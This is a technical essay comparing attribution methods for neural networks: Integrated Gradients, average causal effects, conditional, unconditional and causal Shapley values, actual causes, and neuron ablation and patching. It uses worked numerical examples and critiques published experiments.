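*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes having to choose a baseline as an advantage, because the choice makes the question explicit. It also advises against using an average state that never occurs as the baseline. For example, the average of many weather maps is smoother than the map of any real day.

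One remedy is to use many real inputs as baselines and average the results. *Expected Gradients* draws them from the training data. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a particle physics study in which averaging over ordinary background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) uses only inputs with a neutral prediction, which for a numerical forecast means the average outcome. The scores then explain why a prediction differs from the one we would make knowing nothing about the case.

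Many different inputs can have the same neutral prediction, as the function f(a, b) = ab shows. For a product, IG multiplies each feature's change by the average of the other feature's values at the two ends of the path. Suppose the neutral prediction is 4 and we want to explain the output of 15 at (3, 5):

| Baseline (a, b) | Output at the baseline | IG score of a | IG score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
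| (2, 2) | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | −3 | 14 |

The scores add up to 11 in every row, but a's score ranges from −3 to 9. If the three baselines were equally common, Hentschel's method would average the scores to about 3.2 for a and 7.8 for b. This gives a and b one score each, but these scores only explain why the prediction isn't neutral. A doctor might prefer to compare a patient with healthy people of the same age, and Hentschel accepts that other questions require other baselines.

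### Is IG biased by the other feature?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the same product to argue that IG is misleading. They take (2, 2) as the baseline and compare the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100). In the first case, IG gives a a score of 3.5 and b a score of 7.5. In the second, a gets 51 and b gets 245. (The scores they print are slightly lower, such as 3.4985, which is what a sum of 1,000 steps gives if it takes the gradient at the start of each step.)

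Both inputs have a = 3, so the difference between the two outputs, 15 and 300, is entirely due to b. Yet a's score is almost fifteen times as high for the second input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the value of b biases IG's score for a, and they recommend averaging over b instead.

The ACE does give feature a the same score in both cases. Suppose a averages 2 and b averages 10 in the population, and we use 2 as the reference value for both features. Setting a to 2 for every input gives an average output of 20, and setting it to 3 gives 30. The ACE of a = 3 is therefore 10, whatever value b has in the input we want to explain.

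But IG compares each input with the baseline, not with the other input. Setting a back from 3 to 2 lowers the output by 5 in the first case (from 15 to 10) and by 100 in the second (from 300 to 200). The effect of a depends on b in the function itself, and a method that gives the same score to a in both cases doesn't show this.

There is a better objection to IG, which is that neither 3.5 nor 51 is the effect of changing a alone. Starting from (2, 2), changing only a to 3 adds 2 to the output, and changing only b to 5 adds 6. Changing both adds 11, so there is an extra 3 that requires both changes. IG gives half of this to each feature:

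a: 2 + 1.5 = 3.5

b: 6 + 1.5 = 7.5

At (3, 100) the extra amount is 98, and each feature gets 49 because the path is straight. A path that changes feature a before feature b gives feature a only 2, and one that changes feature b first gives feature a 5. Paths that don't double back can give feature a any share between 2 and 5, and the total is always 11.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a new path that adds the coarse structure of an image before its fine detail, which produces cleaner attribution maps. They note that the mathematical argument for their path does not show that its attributions are faithful to the network, and neither does the argument for the straight-line path.

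### The ACE's axioms and the problem of cancellation

Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that the ACE satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance, symmetry and input invariance, but not completeness. They drop completeness on purpose because they want to measure how strongly each feature influences the output, rather than divide a prediction among the features.

The effects of separate interventions generally don't add up to the total change in the output. In the population above, the ACEs at (3, 5) are 10 for a and 6 for b, which add up to 16, but the output is only 11 higher than at (2, 2). At (3, 100), the ACEs add up to 206, but the output is 296 higher. Individual effects don't generally add up either. At (3, 5), setting a back to 2 lowers the output by 5, and setting b back to 2 lowers it by 9. These effects add up to 14 instead of 11 because both include the extra 3. *Causal Integrated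 Gradients* also treats completeness as a property of attributions that causal effects need not have, so it compares only how methods rank the features.

The exact ACE satisfies implementation invariance and the dummy and linearity axioms because it depends only on the network's outputs. The ACE also satisfies input invariance if its baseline is the average over the feature's range, since shifting the data shifts the range too.

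The claim about symmetry is too strong, because two features that can be swapped without changing the output get equal scores only if they also have the same role in the population. Swapping a and b never changes their product, but in this population, raising a from 2 to 3 adds 10 to the average output, while raising b from 2 to 3 adds only 2.

The ACE violates Sensitivity when effects cancel out. Suppose the output is a × b, and b is 5 for half the population and −5 for the other half. The average output is a × 0 = 0 for every value of a, so the ACE of a is zero everywhere. But raising a from 2 to 3 raises the output by 5 for half the inputs and lowers it by 5 for the rest. For example, the inputs (2, 5) and (3, 5) differ only in a and give outputs of 10 and 15. The ACE attributes none of this difference to a, whereas IG, with (2, 5) as the baseline, attributes all 5 to a.

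This could easily happen in a real network. In a film review classifier, the word "not" might reverse the prediction nearly every time, from positive to negative as often as from negative to positive. Its average effect would then be close to zero.

*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this problem *population masking* and constructs an example with three features. The first, x₁, has a strong curved effect whose size and direction depend on x₂(1 + x₃), which averages to zero. The average curve for x₁ is therefore flat. More data can't solve this, because the effects cancel in the true average.

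Drawing a separate curve for each example before averaging is a simple way to detect effects that cancel in the average. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) recommends such plots because differing slopes mean that a feature's effect depends on the other features. For the product ab, half the lines would slope up and half would slope down. One can also average the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs, which gives 5 here.

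IG avoids the problem only when we look at one prediction at a time. A feature's scores can be positive for some inputs and negative for others, so they can also cancel when averaged. Hentschel notes that many summaries of feature importance therefore average the absolute scores, which measure how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

### Two comparisons on recurrent networks

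Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the methods on the recurrent network from the previous section, which had a single hidden neuron and classified 98.94 per cent of the sequences correctly. Only the first three numbers in each sequence indicate its class.

To find out which inputs it used, they replaced each of the first three in turn with noise and counted how many of a million predictions changed. They also printed a saliency map for each method:

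| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE score | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| IG score | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Predictions changed, out of a million | 1,956 | 9 | 0 |
| Average test error (0.01059 without replacement) | 0.01068 | 0.01072 | 0.01059 |

The paper concludes that the third input's ACE of zero is correct and that its IG score of 0.2 is wrong. The replacements suggest that the third input hardly matters for ordinary sequences. But the maps show only positive scores, so the printed zero could also represent a negative ACE.

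IG's score of 0.2 isn't necessarily an error either. The score would be zero if the output never responded to the third input, so the output must respond to it somewhere on the path between the baseline and the sequence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the score to the strong correlations between the inputs, but IG's formula uses only the network, one sequence and the baseline, so correlations in the data can affect the score only through what the network has learned. One possible explanation is that the first two inputs determine the class in ordinary sequences, but the third has some influence on the path, where the other two are weaker. Replacing one input at a time couldn't reveal this influence, because the other two inputs still indicated the class.

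The ranking of the first two inputs is harder to judge. Replacing the first input changed over 200 times as many predictions as replacing the second, which agrees with IG's ranking and contradicts the ACE's. But replacing the second raised the average test error slightly more, which agrees with the ACE's ranking.

The test error rose by 0.00013, but nine changed predictions could raise the error rate by at most 0.000009, so the two measures can't both be counts of wrong labels in the same million sequences. The test error probably measures how far the outputs are from the correct values. If so, the second input has a slightly larger effect on the outputs, and the first has a larger effect on the final decisions. Both effects are tiny, and even the first input changed only 0.2 per cent of the predictions, so replacing two inputs at once would have been a more informative test.

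The second comparison used the aeroplane landings from the previous section. The ACE maps clearly distinguished the landing on the slippery runway from a normal one by highlighting the last seven seconds. The IG maps showed no such stark difference between the two flights.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues count this in favour of the ACE. But the match with the flight data recorder report can't confirm which inputs the network used, and if the network processed both landings similarly, similar maps would be correct. The contrast in the ACE maps may also partly reflect how unusual the flight was. The ACE of a reading depends on where it lies on the feature's average curve, and a skidding aeroplane produces extreme readings, which can get large scores wherever the curve is steep. A direct test would be to replace the readings from those seven seconds with readings from a normal landing and measure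 how much the prediction changes.

Sundararajan and colleagues were able to check some IG scores against the network's architecture. The network predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, and IG gave several atoms identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers inspected the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute equally. This confirmed that the scores should be equal, but not that their size was correct.

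### Which question each method answers

The ACE measures how a network's output responds, on average over a population, when we set a feature to a given value. A bank could use it to check whether its credit model generally lowers an applicant's score as debt rises. It doesn't measure how much debt mattered for a particular applicant, because the effect may depend on their income. To measure that, the bank can change the debt figure in the application and run the model again, which gives the individual effect exactly.

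IG divides the difference between one prediction and the baseline's prediction among the features. The total is the causal effect of changing all the features at once. Geiger and colleagues use this fact to calculate, from the IG scores of a layer inside a network, the result of replacing the whole layer. The individual shares are not causal effects of this kind, because they also depend on the path from the baseline to the input.

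IG is most useful when there are too many features to change one by one. Changing each pixel of a 100 by 100 image separately would take 10,000 extra runs, while IG takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. Changing a single pixel also often has almost no effect on the output. One can use IG to find regions that might matter, then overwrite each region as a whole and measure how the output changes.

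## Input features that influence one another

The average causal effect (ACE) assumes that changing one input leaves the others unchanged, but real features often influence one another. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, by Reddy and colleagues, gives the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Socioeconomic status affects education and job role, and education affects job role, but an ordinary network receives the three as separate numbers. If we raise the education input, the job input stays the same, so the network predicts the income of someone with more education in the same job.

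### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose we change a feature x from a to b. Let Z be the features that x directly influences, and let Z_a and Z_b be the values they take when x is a or b. Reddy and colleagues define three average effects on the network's output ŷ:

total = E[ŷ | do(x = b)] − E[ŷ | do(x = a)]

direct = E[ŷ | do(x = b, Z = Z_a)] − E[ŷ | do(x = a, Z = Z_a)]

indirect = E[ŷ | do(x = a, Z = Z_b)] − E[ŷ | do(x = a, Z = Z_a)]

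For example, a network could predict income, in thousands of dollars, as 2 × years of education + 5 × job level. If a person's job level in the real world is half their years of education, raising education from 12 years to 16 also raises job level from 6 to 8. The prediction rises from 54 to 72, a total effect of 18. Changing only education raises the prediction by 8, which is the direct effect. Keeping education at 12 but raising job level to 8, the level that 16 years of education would have led to, raises the prediction by 10, which is the indirect effect.

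Reddy and colleagues write that the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This holds here because the function is linear, but not in general. If the network multiplied education by job level, the total effect would be 128 − 72 = 56, while the direct and indirect effects would be 24 each, or 48 together. The remaining 8 arises only when education and job level both change, like the extra amount that Integrated Gradients (IG) splits between two features.

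The distinction between direct and indirect effects matters for fairness. Reddy and colleagues argue that socioeconomic status should not directly affect predicted income, although it may do so indirectly through education and job role.

In an ordinary network the indirect effect of every input is zero, because no input feeds into another. We can measure the direct effect of 8 exactly by running the network twice. The indirect effect of 10 also depends on a rule outside the network, that job level is half of education, and is only as accurate as that rule.

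### Shapley values and absent features

Many researchers instead divide the credit for a prediction among linked features. The most popular way to do so is the Shapley value, a feature's average effect over every order of adding the features. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If v(S) is the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, the Shapley value of feature i is

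φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i, and n is the total number of features. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so computing v(S) requires values for the absent features. The *unconditional* version, also called marginal or interventional, draws them from their usual distribution, regardless of the known features' values. The *conditional* version draws them only from cases in which the known features have their present values.

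Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ is a fair coin that gives 0 or 1 and x₂ is an exact copy of it. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

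In the unconditional version, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5, because either coin reveals the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

Janzing and colleagues object to giving x₂ half the credit when the function ignores it. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers we feed to the algorithm. The real features may be linked, but we can set each number independently. Intervening on some of the numbers leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged, so the do-operator gives the unconditional version. This argument doesn't require knowing how the real features influence one another.

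The popular software package SHAP also computes unconditional values, but only as an approximation. In 2017 its designers, Lundberg and Lee, defined the values conditionally and used the unconditional version because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the unconditional version should have been the definition, and they wrote their paper partly to stop others from changing the software to compute conditional values.

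Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds that the conditional version treats correlation as causation. With two features, it averages the results of two opposite causal assumptions, even when neither is true. If x₁ caused x₂ and got the credit for everything that knowing it reveals, the coins would get 0.5 and 0. If x₂ caused x₁, they would get 0 and 0.5.

The argument for conditioning is that the unconditional version relies on inputs that never occur. To find v for x₂ alone, we have to run the function on (0, 1), even though the coins always match. Rozenfeld, who prefers the unconditional version, gives the example of a child too young to drive who has a driving licence. A network was not trained on such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

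Unconditional and conditional Shapley values can differ greatly. The function 101x₁ − 100x₂ equals x₁ whenever the coins match. For the input (1, 1), its unconditional Shapley values are 50.5 and −50, while the conditional values are still 0.25 each. Sarpong and Commey recount that Aas, Jullum and Løland made a similar argument for risk management, objecting that the unconditional version can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

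But the large values are also a warning, because this function's output would jump to 101 or −100 if a data-entry error made the two inputs differ. The conditional values don't show this risk.

Janzing and colleagues tried to settle the question by testing linear models on simulated data and on smartphone records of human movement, with 1,000 trials in each experiment. The unconditional values had much smaller errors than the conditional ones. However, the experiments took the correct answer to be each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the formula for the unconditional Shapley value of a linear function. The unconditional values could therefore be wrong only through sampling error.

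*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on the purpose. The unconditional version suits someone who wants to know what the model does with its inputs, such as a bank checking whether its credit model uses an applicant's gender. The conditional version suits someone who wants to learn about the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) mentions blood cancer research in which conditional values identified more of the genes that truly mattered. However, conditional values are harder to compute because, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out, one has to model how the absent features depend on the known ones.

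I would put the choice more narrowly for networks: only the unconditional version guarantees that a feature the network ignores gets no credit.

### Shapley values that use a causal graph

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) agree with Janzing and colleagues that one should intervene on the known features, but they intervene in the world instead of at the network's inputs. Setting education to 16 years changes the absent job level as it would for a real person. Setting the job level doesn't change education, because a job doesn't cause earlier schooling.

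*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead restricts the orders in which features are added, so that a cause always comes before its effects. It usually fills in absent features by conditioning on the present ones.

In the income example, suppose the average person has 12 years of education and a job level of 6, and we want to explain why the prediction for someone with 16 years and a job level of 8 is 18 above average. Each method divides the 18 differently:

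| Version | Education | Job level |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 8 | 10 |
| Conditional | 9 | 9 |
| Causal | 13 | 5 |
| Asymmetric | 18 | 0 |

The unconditional version gives education only its direct effect. The causal version adds half of the indirect effect, because education comes before job level in half of the orders. Heskes and colleagues can report the direct and indirect parts separately, which here are 8 and 5. The asymmetric version gives education its direct effect and the whole indirect effect. Reddy and colleagues note that a causal Shapley value generally isn't a causal effect of the feature, since it also averages over interventions on other features. For example, the 13 in the table is neither education's direct effect nor its total effect.

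Heskes and colleagues applied the methods to a large set of decision trees that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from inputs including the season and the weather. The researchers specified the causal order themselves, with the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The unconditional values were almost the same for the two days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, and the causal values attributed them to both the season and the temperature.

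Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because psychologists have found that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal, and 13 degrees in Washington is cold for October but warm for December. This is a reason to expect people to find the explanation natural, which the researchers left for user studies to confirm, but it isn't evidence about how the model works.

Asymmetric values can also change abruptly. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. When the output is 1, each coin gets 0.25. If we specify that the first coin causally precedes the second but has no influence on it, the first coin gets 0 and the second gets 0.5. Knowing only the first coin's result doesn't change the expected output, so whichever coin comes second gets all the credit. Heskes and colleagues show that the causal values don't change in this case.

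The causal values depend on the direction of a real influence. In the earlier example with two matching coins, they are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ if x₁ causes x₂, but 0.25 each if x₂ causes x₁. The data and the network are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the causal graph. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) finds the same even split between X and M when X causes M and the predictor uses only M.

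Users therefore need a reliable graph. The software package *shapr* (2025) requires users to specify a partial causal order and the groups of features that share a hidden cause. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from data with the PC algorithm, which tests which features are statistically independent. Such tests can rule out many graphs, but if the data cover only two matching coins, they cannot show which one is the copy.

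Even with a causal graph of the features, the result describes the model rather than the real outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) criticises causal Shapley values for giving negative relevance to a *suppressor*, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model remove noise from another feature. For example, a model could estimate a person's weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from the reading on a scale. A negative score for clothes is correct as a claim about the model, which predicts a lower weight when the clothes are heavier, but wrong as a claim about the person, because heavy clothes don't make anyone lighter.

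### Building the links into the network

Reddy and colleagues add trainable connections between the input neurons wherever the graph has an arrow, for instance from education to job role. In the first phase of each training round, they freeze these connections and train the rest of the network as usual. In the second, they take from the data only the features that have no causes in the graph, compute the others through the new connections, and train these connections and the rest of the network together. A penalty keeps the computed features close to the recorded ones.

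Changing education in the trained network also changes the job role, so education also affects the prediction indirectly. The method computes these indirect effects with a version of the Taylor approximation used for the ACE. It assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once, and it can't explain a network already trained without the extra connections.

They compared the resulting total effects with the true ones on four data sets. The table shows the average root-mean-square error:

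| Data set | Source of the graph | Added connections | ACE | Causal Shapley | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Built into the data | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Fuel economy of cars | Drawn by the researchers | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Lung cancer | Treated as known | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Proteins in cells | Treated as known | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.05 |

For the cars, the researchers drew the graph from general knowledge and then used the language model GPT-3.5 to check whether each arrow was correct. A language model's agreement is weak support, especially for a graph they then used to calculate the "true" effects.

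Adding the connections gave the lowest average error on all four data sets, but on lung cancer the lead over causal Shapley values was only 0.02, with a spread of 0.33 between runs. In the artificial data, the first feature affects the outcome only through the other two. Removing its outgoing connections doubled the error for that feature from 0.04 to 0.08, which is the clearest evidence that the connections help.

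The comparison with the other methods is less informative, because the true effects here are effects in the data, not in the network. IG and Shapley values divide a prediction among the input features, so they can differ from a total effect without being wrong about the network.

Reddy and colleagues could check indirect effects only on the artificial data, where they knew the equations. The error was 1.67 with their method and 1.72 with causal Shapley values, but causal Shapley values did slightly better on a second measure, which compares the shapes of the curves. There is therefore little evidence that the method captures the indirect effects it was designed to capture. The connections also made predictions less accurate for the cars, raising the error from 0.008 to 0.013.

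### Variation that a feature inherits

To credit a feature only with the variation that it adds itself, Saha and colleagues write each feature as a function of independent noise terms, one for each feature. Let U_j be the noise term of feature j and U_I the noise terms of a set I of other features. The intrinsic contribution of feature j, given I, is

[Var(E[ŷ | U_I, U_j]) − Var(E[ŷ | U_I])] / Var(ŷ)

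This is the extra share of the output's variance that we can explain once we also know U_j. The share can depend on I, so Saha and colleagues average it over either all orders of the features, as in a Shapley value, or only those in which causes come before effects.

Suppose the first feature has a variance of 4, the second is the first plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and the network outputs the second. The output has a variance of 5, so the first feature gets 80 per cent of the credit and the second gets 20 per cent, although the network never uses the first. The measure assigns credit to the features where the variation in the predictions originates, which may not be the features that the network uses.

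In practice nobody observes the noise terms, so Saha and colleagues estimate them with a causal normalising flow, a generative model that learns to turn independent noise into realistic data in the order that a causal graph specifies. They tested the method on artificial data, data about cars and data about 6,172 criminal defendants. They took the equations for the artificial data and the graph for the cars from Reddy and colleagues, and based the graph for the defendants on earlier work.

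On the artificial data, the first feature, W, got almost no credit. Saha and colleagues say this is expected because W affects the outcome only through the other two features. But their definition doesn't imply that such a feature should get little credit, as the 80 per cent in the example above shows. W is the source of much of the variation in the other two features, so the low score needs another explanation. The effects of W may partly cancel out, since a higher W tends to lower one term of the outcome and raise the other.

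The researchers didn't know the true contributions, so they set to zero the features that each method ranked as unimportant and measured how much the output changed. A smaller change is better. For the cars, their method scored 0.252 and the best competitor 0.272. For the defendants, the scores were about 0.52 and 0.55. On the artificial data, eight of the nine methods tied at 0.19.

These results suggest that the rankings are reasonable, but they don't test the main idea, because setting an input to zero measures its direct influence on the network, regardless of what causes the input to vary. In the example with two features, a method that attributed the whole effect to the second feature would score better on this test.

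### Actual causes of a single prediction

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) look for sets of features that caused a particular prediction, instead of giving each feature a score. They use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, under which a set of features is an *actual cause* if changing it would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other features held at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set would have been enough.

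In one example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats any score of at least 0.5 as high risk. Without high expenses the score would have been 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high-risk rating. Removing the applicant's negative cash flow alone doesn't bring the score below 0.5, because in the causal model the applicant would then have unsecured exposure, which keeps the score high. If we remove the negative cash flow and hold the exposure at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

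The algorithm finds all the smallest causes by ruling out whole groups of possible changes at once. For now, it works only with true-or-false features.

For a case study, Strobel and colleagues trained a network to predict which households in the main US food-assistance programme had errors in their applications. They took the causal graph from the federal regulation that defines who is eligible. Ten of the 20 features are basic facts, such as whether a household includes an elderly person, and the other ten follow from them by rules. For example, "elderly or disabled member" is true if either of two basic facts is true. Because the graph comes from the regulation, it is unusually reliable, though it leaves out deductions, state waivers and some special cases.

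The network flagged households with 11 different profiles. The median number of causes per profile was 23 with the causal model and 50 when the researchers treated the features as independent. They then applied each of the 1,118 changes from the independent version again, this time letting the causal model's rules update the other features. In 167 cases, or 14.9 per cent, the change no longer altered the network's decision, so these causes were spurious under the model. Another 166 exactly matched a cause found with the causal model. The remaining 785 still altered the decision, but a smaller change would have been enough.

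Changing a spurious cause in this sense does change the network's answer, but the altered input describes an impossible household, such as one with an elderly member and no "elderly or disabled member". Knowing about this effect is useful to a developer testing how the network responds to corrupted records, but not to a household asking what it could have done differently.

The 14.9 per cent figure shouldn't be generalised, because the network was only slightly better than guessing, with an accuracy of 62.8 per cent compared with 60.3 per cent for always giving the more common answer. In a larger test with randomly generated causal models, only 5.0 per cent of the causes were spurious. However, treating the features as independent recovered just a third of the true smallest causes, so most of the errors in that test were missing causes and causes that were larger than necessary.

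## Effects of neurons and layers inside the network

The do-operator works on anything a network computes between its input and output. Researchers use it to find which components produce a particular behaviour. A component can be a single neuron, a filter (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image) or a whole layer.

### Choosing a replacement value

To intervene on a component, researchers run the network, overwrite the component's activation (the value it has just computed) and let the later layers continue from there. They have several options for the new value:

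- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses the activation from another input, usually drawn at random.
- *Optimal ablation*, from Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses the constant that harms the network's performance least.
- *Activation patching* uses the activation from a second input that researchers chose because it differs from the first in one particular way.

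The measured effect depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. In the example network from the first section, the output is 10 + 2h, and for the input (5, 2) the neuron h is 3 and the output is 16. Suppose h averages 1 over the data and is 2 on a randomly drawn input. Zero ablation then lowers the output by 6, mean ablation by 4 and resample ablation by 2. All three effects are exact, but each has a different baseline.

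Zero is the simplest baseline, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. If a neuron's activation is always close to 5, the later layers have never received a zero from it and may respond erratically. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to reduce a model to the components needed for one task, and had to keep more components to maintain good performance when it used zero ablation.

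Replacing an activation with its average may give it a value that never occurs, as with input baselines. Resample ablation always uses a value the network produced on some input, but combines it with activations from a different input. Its results also depend on which input supplies the value. McGrath and colleagues found so much variation that they averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise as similar as possible. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

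λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the partner's activation. For example, if the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2. Instead of removing the neuron's signal that the statement is true, this replaces it with a signal that the statement is false, twice as strong as the one a false statement produces.

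Activation patching lets researchers choose which inputs to compare. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the usual procedure as three runs. The first run uses a clean input and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted input that leads to a wrong answer. The third uses the corrupted input again but substitutes one activation from the clean run, to measure how far this restores the right answer.

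Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched activations in a network that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. While the network processed the sound of rain, they replaced the first feedforward module's activation with the one from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the second or third module had the same result. Because patching any one of the three modules was enough to change the answer, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributes.

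The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, A and B, which are both 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Inserting the clean A into the corrupted run restores the output to 3. Inserting the corrupted A into the clean run leaves the output at 3, because B is still 3. The first patch tests whether A is sufficient for the output, and the second tests whether A is necessary.

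### Effects along one path

Changing a component also changes the later components that depend on it. As with linked input features, the total effect includes the effects of these changes, whereas the direct effect is the change in the prediction when all the other components are held at their original values.

For example, suppose z is 4, a later component subtracts half of z, and the output is the sum, 4 − 2 = 2. If we set z to 0 and let the later component change, the output is 0, so the total effect is −2. If we instead hold the later component at −2, the output is −2, so the direct effect is −4. The total effect is smaller in magnitude because the later component cancels half of z's contribution.

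Direct effects are easy to compute in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment (token) in the text. Attention layers, each made up of several attention heads, copy information between tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to the stream, and a final step turns the sum into a score for each possible next token. If we hold the scaling in the final step constant, each layer's direct effect on a score is the part of the score that comes from its output. *Path patching* lets a change travel along only one chosen route through the network.

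Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, apply a similar idea to image classifiers, but change the weights instead of the activations. They start with one class, such as the digit 3, and cut the connections from each neuron in the last hidden layer to the output for that class. They call a neuron critical if this significantly lowers the class's score over a set of images, and harmful if it raises the score. They then work back towards the input one layer at a time, cutting only the connections that lead to critical neurons, so they don't have to test every connection in the network. Cutting all of a neuron's outgoing connections would be the same as zero ablation.

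One study tested the method on a small digit classifier and four larger networks. Over 1,000 runs, it weakened the connections by different amounts instead of cutting them, and between 98 and 100 per cent of the critical neurons appeared in every run. This consistency is limited evidence for the method, because the significance test is a t-test, which ignores the overall scale of the effects. If weakening a connection by half has about half the effect of cutting it, the test gives the same result. The test also has a 5 per cent threshold, so about one in 20 neurons with no average effect would pass by chance without a correction for the number of tests.

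The resulting saliency maps changed less than those of other methods, including Integrated Gradients (IG), when the researchers added noise to the images. When they removed the image regions that each method ranked highest, their method did better than most others on the two smaller data sets, but all methods performed about equally on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

The best evidence that the critical neurons matter is that accuracy on a class fell drastically when the researchers masked less than 20 per cent of its critical neurons. Even half of the critical neurons made up less than 4 per cent of the network. A comparison with masking the same number of random neurons would have made this evidence more convincing. The researchers also report that masking harmful neurons corrected some wrong predictions, but they plot the results separately for each class and give no overall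 figure for the improvement.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablating or patching every component separately takes one run per component, and a large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Several methods therefore use gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define a neuron's *internal influence* as the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. If g is the part of the network after the neuron's layer, and z_j is the neuron's activation, then

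influence_j = E[∂g / ∂z_j]

The inputs can be a single image, all images of a class, or the points on IG's path from a baseline to an image. The output can be the difference between two scores. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the top of the car, where the two types differ.

To test the measure, Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential neurons in one layer of an image classifier and set the rest to zero. The reduced network recognised 71 per cent of chainsaws, compared with 14 per cent for the full network, and neither produced false positives. When they instead selected neurons by average activation, which can be high even in neurons that don't affect the output, the reduced network recognised only 21 per cent.

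*Conductance*, from *How Important Is a Neuron?* by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), also takes into account how much the neuron changes. It divides IG's attributions among the neurons in a layer using the chain rule. For a neuron h, a network F and a path from a baseline x′ to an input x,

Cond_h(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

Conductance multiplies the output's gradient with respect to h by the change in h at each small step along the path, and adds up the results. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that this is the same as applying a path version of IG to the neurons themselves, which makes conductance faster to compute. Like IG's scores, the conductances in any one layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

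Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example where the two measures disagree. If h = −x and the output is h, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The conductance of h is −1, whereas its influence is +1. The influence score is correct as a measure of how the output changes when h rises, although Dhamdhere and colleagues call it incorrect because it doesn't account for h falling as x rises.

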